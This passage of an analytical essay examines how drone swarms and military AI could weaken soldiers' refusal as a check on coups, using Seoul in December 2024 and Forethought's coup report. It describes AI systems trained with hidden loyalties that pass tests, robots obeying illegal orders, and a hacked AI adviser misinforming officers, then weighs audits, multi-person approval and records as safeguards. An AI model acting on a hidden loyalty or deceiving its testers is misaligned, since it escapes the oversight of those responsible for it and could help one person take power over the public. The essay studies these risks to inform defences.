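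Open interfaces, which let different companies' products work together, make it easier to replace a supplier. In his June memo, Hegseth told the new office to set and enforce joint technical standards and open-architecture requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs*. Such standards help most with well-defined messages, such as a drone's position. Language models are harder to swap, because two models can respond differently to the same sentence. An army that switched models would have to repeat its tests and retrain its users, who may have spent years learning how the first model behaves.

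Both remedies depend on people who can tell whether the supplier is right. A technician in the sergeant's brigade could find the battery setting, ask why it was 30 percent and try 20 on a training flight. The new careers should help, though ten robotics technicians are too few for an army with dozens of brigades. Armies also have to keep such people when technology companies want to hire them.

The Pentagon has meanwhile cut some of its existing expertise. In 2025 Hegseth reduced its independent testing office from 126 civilian jobs to 30. Government auditors found this summer that the office was monitoring only 15 of about 110 active programmes on one fast-track route for buying weapons. Brigade technicians can report faults in the systems they receive, but they can't easily replace testers who examine a system before the Pentagon buys thousands of copies.

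## Fewer people needed to use force

An army with smaller staffs and larger swarms has fewer people who could refuse to take part in an attack. This matters most if a leader wants to use the army against his own country's parliament or public.

Until now, leaders have needed many people to use force on their behalf. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI might erode human influence over institutions, describes two ways this restrains a government. The government can't harm or antagonise its soldiers and police too much, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did, and they can also refuse particular orders. According to the paper, automation could weaken both restraints. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) adds that rulers usually have to reward their supporters, but don't have to reward autonomous weapons.

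A leader who needs fewer people can also be choosier about them. Suppose one soldier in 20 would obey any order. An army of 10,000 then has 500 such soldiers, too few for an operation that needs 1,000. If a swarm lets 20 people do the same job, the leader has 25 times as many as he needs, provided he can identify them. Small groups also keep secrets better. If each participant has an independent 1 percent chance of warning somebody, the chance of a warning is nearly 100 percent with 1,000 participants but only 18 percent with 20.

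Replacing soldiers with machines may also weaken the restraint on foreign wars. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that a war is politically easier to start when it puts fewer soldiers at risk.

### Seoul, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* calls this an attempted "self-coup", in which a sitting leader illegally paralyses other state institutions to gain power. Yoon ordered the forces to drag lawmakers out of the building. But enough lawmakers got in to vote against martial law within two and a half hours, and his cabinet lifted it about six hours after he declared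 it.

I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* reports that soldiers and police carried out the orders half-heartedly and that some actively resisted. The motion needed the votes of 151 of the Assembly's 300 members and received 190, so it would have failed if the troops had kept out 40 more of its supporters.

Other people helped stop Yoon. Lawmakers and citizens barricaded the Assembly's entrances, according to Just Security. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* emphasises the Assembly, which impeached Yoon, and the Constitutional Court, which removed him in April 2025. But these institutions could act only because the troops hadn't shut the Assembly down. In 1952, a South Korean president ignored the Assembly's vote to lift martial law. The soldiers' reluctance therefore probably decided the outcome that night, although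 the evidence can't fully separate its effect from that of the barricades.

Such reluctance would not have held back armed drones programmed to keep everyone out. Whether Yoon could have used them would have depended on the people who controlled them.

### Routes to a seizure of power

Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of how leaders might escape this restraint. Several of the routes to seizing power that it describes involve armed forces.

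The simplest case is open loyalty to one person. In one of the report's scenarios, a country rushes robot soldiers into service during a crisis with a rival. Its designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey.

Somebody at an AI company, in the government or in a foreign intelligence service could also give a system a hidden loyalty, training it to pass its tests and later serve that person's interests. Or a small group with much better hacking tools than anyone else could take over an army's machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that such an attack would disable a country's forces and hand them to the attacker. Forethought also considers someone secretly building a private force in automated factories.

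Coup plotters might need to control only part of the military. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions, as long as the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Forethought acknowledges that these routes depend on AI far more capable than any in 2025. Its report assumes systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Software that moves a group of uncrewed boats five kilometres east is far less capable. The report describes scenarios but gives no evidence of how likely they are. Still, even without full automation, each reduction in the number of people a leader needs weakens the restraint a little.

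One of the scenarios needs much less automation. Most officers in an army rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to inform all of them at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coups often succeed because potential opponents think resistance is hopeless. The soldiers could still refuse, but each would believe that nobody else was refusing. Armies already have shared decision-support systems, so this scenario deserves more attention than the robot armies. The plot would fail if officers phoned each other to check, unless the plotters also controlled the phones.

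### The people a swarm still needs

Swarms still need people to run them. DARPA's swarm of 174 vehicles needed an operator, a commander, a health engineer, a field operations officer and field support staff, any of whom could refuse to help.

But support workers may not know what they are helping with. A mechanic who charges a battery on Monday can't undo that work when he learns on Tuesday night what the flight was for. His refusal might also come too late, since a crisis can be as short as the six-hour one in Seoul.

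For small drones, the objection is stronger than this reply suggests. If the sergeant's 40 drones can each fly for an hour, keeping them all in the air for six hours takes 240 flights, and her support staff must supply 200 charged batteries after the first launch. They could therefore stop the operation within about an hour if they knew its purpose and enough of them refused. Vehicles that fly longer, or machines that change the batteries, would take away that power.

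A ruler who seizes the parliament building still has to govern. Duck of Minerva's article objects that leaders need large bureaucracies and political institutions to survive, and that autonomous weapons can't change this. Forethought answers that AI could also replace civil servants and strikers. This is possible, but it requires much more than a swarm. For now, automation seems more likely to help someone take power than keep it without other people's cooperation.

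### Rival forces and courts

Rulers have long protected themselves from coups by dividing their forces, which political scientists call counterbalancing. A ruler might set up a presidential guard or a militarised police force that reports to him separately from the army (Hamilton College, *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*). In *Preventing Coups d’état*, De Bruin (2018) used data from many countries and 16 case studies, and found that coups are less likely to succeed when the forces are divided. This is mainly because the division gives some soldiers a reason to resist, and less because it makes coordination harder.

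This result gives some hope for automated armies, but only if different people control the different forces. A naval officer who directs one swarm may have good reason to stop an army officer who is misusing another, but the swarms have no such motive. If both swarms accept instructions from the same headquarters account, they are effectively a single force.

De Bruin also studied coups against rulers, whereas Yoon was the ruler. A guard that answers to the president can protect him from the army without protecting parliament from him. Weeks after his impeachment, Yoon used presidential security forces to resist arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). Restraining a president requires some forces or approvals that he does not control alone.

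Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), on De Bruin's later book, reports that division can breed resentment in the army and provoke new coup attempts. It also makes an attempted coup more likely to grow into a civil war.

Courts also remain a check on leaders. A South Korean court has since sentenced Yoon to life in prison for rebellion, though he has appealed. But courts need people to enforce their decisions. A judge's order to return a swarm to its base has no effect unless the person at the controls obeys it or someone else can recall the drones.

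### Soldiers who obey and machines that refuse

Human soldiers are an unreliable safeguard. In September 1973, Chile's military overthrew President Salvador Allende. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), 17 years of dictatorship followed, with thousands of people reportedly killed and tens of thousands tortured. In 1980, South Korean troops killed large numbers of civilians in Gwangju.

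A restraint that sometimes fails can still be valuable, because a leader who isn't sure his soldiers will obey may decide not to give the order. *Military Dissent and Protest* (Pion-Berlin, 2022) describes research on the Middle East and Latin America which found that protesters' fate depends heavily on decisions at military headquarters. This suggests that automation would do more damage if a president could instruct a swarm directly than if his orders still had to pass through generals who could refuse.

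Chile also complicates the argument, because its soldiers obeyed their generals and disobeyed their president. Machines that obeyed only the lawful government might have prevented the coup. Replacing soldiers with machines therefore removes a danger to elected leaders as well as a restraint on them, and which effect matters more depends on whether a country has more reason to fear its soldiers or its elected leaders.

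Another reply is that designers could build machines that refuse some orders. *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* notes that many people think such weapons could comply better with the laws of war. It also notes that Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they can't refuse an illegal order. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, examine whether a machine should refuse an order that appears manifestly unlawful or unethical.

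The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* calls the idea of military AI that can refuse orders a non-starter, because armies want machines to extend their will. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports this, since one of the government's fears was that a model might refuse a task.

It is also hard to specify when a machine should refuse an order. Yoon was the lawful president, and his decree looked like an official document. One of its legal defects was that he hadn't let his cabinet deliberate properly, and software at the Assembly's gates would have had no good way to detect that. A narrow rule such as "never block the entrance to the legislature" would have worked better, because a machine can follow it without settling a constitutional dispute. But such a rule covers only the cases people thought of in advance, and whoever controls the software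 updates may be able to delete it.

### Several approvers and separate commanders

Forethought suggests that orders to a large group of autonomous weapons should need approval from several people, with more approvals for bigger changes to the group's objectives. Suppose three named officials must all approve an order, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of answering within ten minutes. Even if all of them would approve a legitimate order, it has only a 51 percent chance of getting through in time. If any three of five officials can approve it, the chance rises to 94 percent.

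Outsiders can read the law to find out who the approvers are and who can dismiss them. Five approvers may be no more of a check than one if the president can dismiss them all at will. The law doesn't show whether the software enforces the approval rule, so an inspector would have to test it by submitting an order with only two approvals. A ten-minute delay is tolerable before a planned operation but too long when a missile is incoming. Defensive systems therefore need an exemption, which a plotter would try to extend to other uses.

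The alternative is to leave junior officers in charge of small groups of drones, so that a general can use a large force only through them. If 1,000 drones are split into groups of 50, 20 officers have a chance to refuse an order. The army would save fewer posts than if each officer controlled more drones. Orders would also take longer to reach every group, and neighbouring groups would have to coordinate.

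Outsiders can count the commanders on an organisation chart, but they need access to the software to know whether one account can override all 20. Forethought also wants several companies to supply military AI, but warns that this doesn't help much if they all use the same developer's AI systems to design their products.

### Records and limits on domestic use

Keeping records slows an operation the least, because software can write them while it works. A legislative committee could compare the orders a swarm received with what its commanders reported, but only if the record survives intact. South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Yoon had falsified the official martial-law proclamation and later destroyed it. Overseers need their own copy of the record, or at least a digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record.

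Outsiders can use a file's digital fingerprint to check that nobody has changed the file, without reading the secrets in it, but they can't use it to check that the file was complete or true to begin with. Records also mostly help after the event, when the overseers may no longer be in office. Overseers could find out sooner from a live copy of the records, but that would give spies another place to look for military secrets.

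More speculatively, Forethought proposes a hard rule that fully autonomous weapons never fire on a country's own citizens. Human soldiers would deal with any insurrection, though the weapons could still fight foreign invaders at home. The rule wouldn't slow the weapons abroad, but at home somebody would have to decide quickly who counts as an invader. Yoon called his opponents "anti-state" forces, according to WFTV's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. A leader with that attitude would be tempted to label opponents as foreign agents in the software.

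A limit based on place is easier to check. A law could bar armed drones from operating over the capital without approval from outside the executive, and inspectors could test the boundary. Waiting for approval would slow the defence of the capital, so air defences would again need separate rules. The law should also cover unarmed drones, because the sergeant's search software could find protesters as easily as a missing helicopter crew.

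### Checks for hidden loyalties

Hidden loyalties are the hardest danger to check for from outside. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that testers who could only question a model mostly missed a loyalty planted in it, while inspecting the training data worked better. The models were small, and the result may not hold for larger ones. But it suggests that a government shouldn't treat a supplier's assurance and a few days of questioning the model as sufficient.

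Forethought recommends giving independent auditors access to a model's internals and training data, and ideally to the code that trained it. Companies will resist because this material is among their most valuable secrets. The public would also have to trust the auditors, since it couldn't repeat their work. The checks take time before a system enters service, but they don't slow it down in battle. A new version may need a new audit, though, which delays urgent repairs. An audit also proves little if the army can't confirm that it installed the version the auditors examined.

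A leader who wants to seize power could try to remove any of these safeguards. Forethought argues that they can still help, because many leaders might try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, and other officials may notice and resist the removal. Officials are more likely to do so when the safeguard is a law that names five approvers than when it is a setting that one engineer can change overnight. Forethought also counts contracts among the safeguards that a government can't change alone, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that a government can drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes.

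The most persuasive public argument for removing humans from control would probably be that a rival's forces act faster. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that countries might therefore do best to insist that their adversaries keep humans in control, even if they don't trust those humans. An agreement to do this would reduce the pressure on both sides to remove humans, but it would be difficult to verify because a drone's appearance doesn't show how many human approvals it needs.
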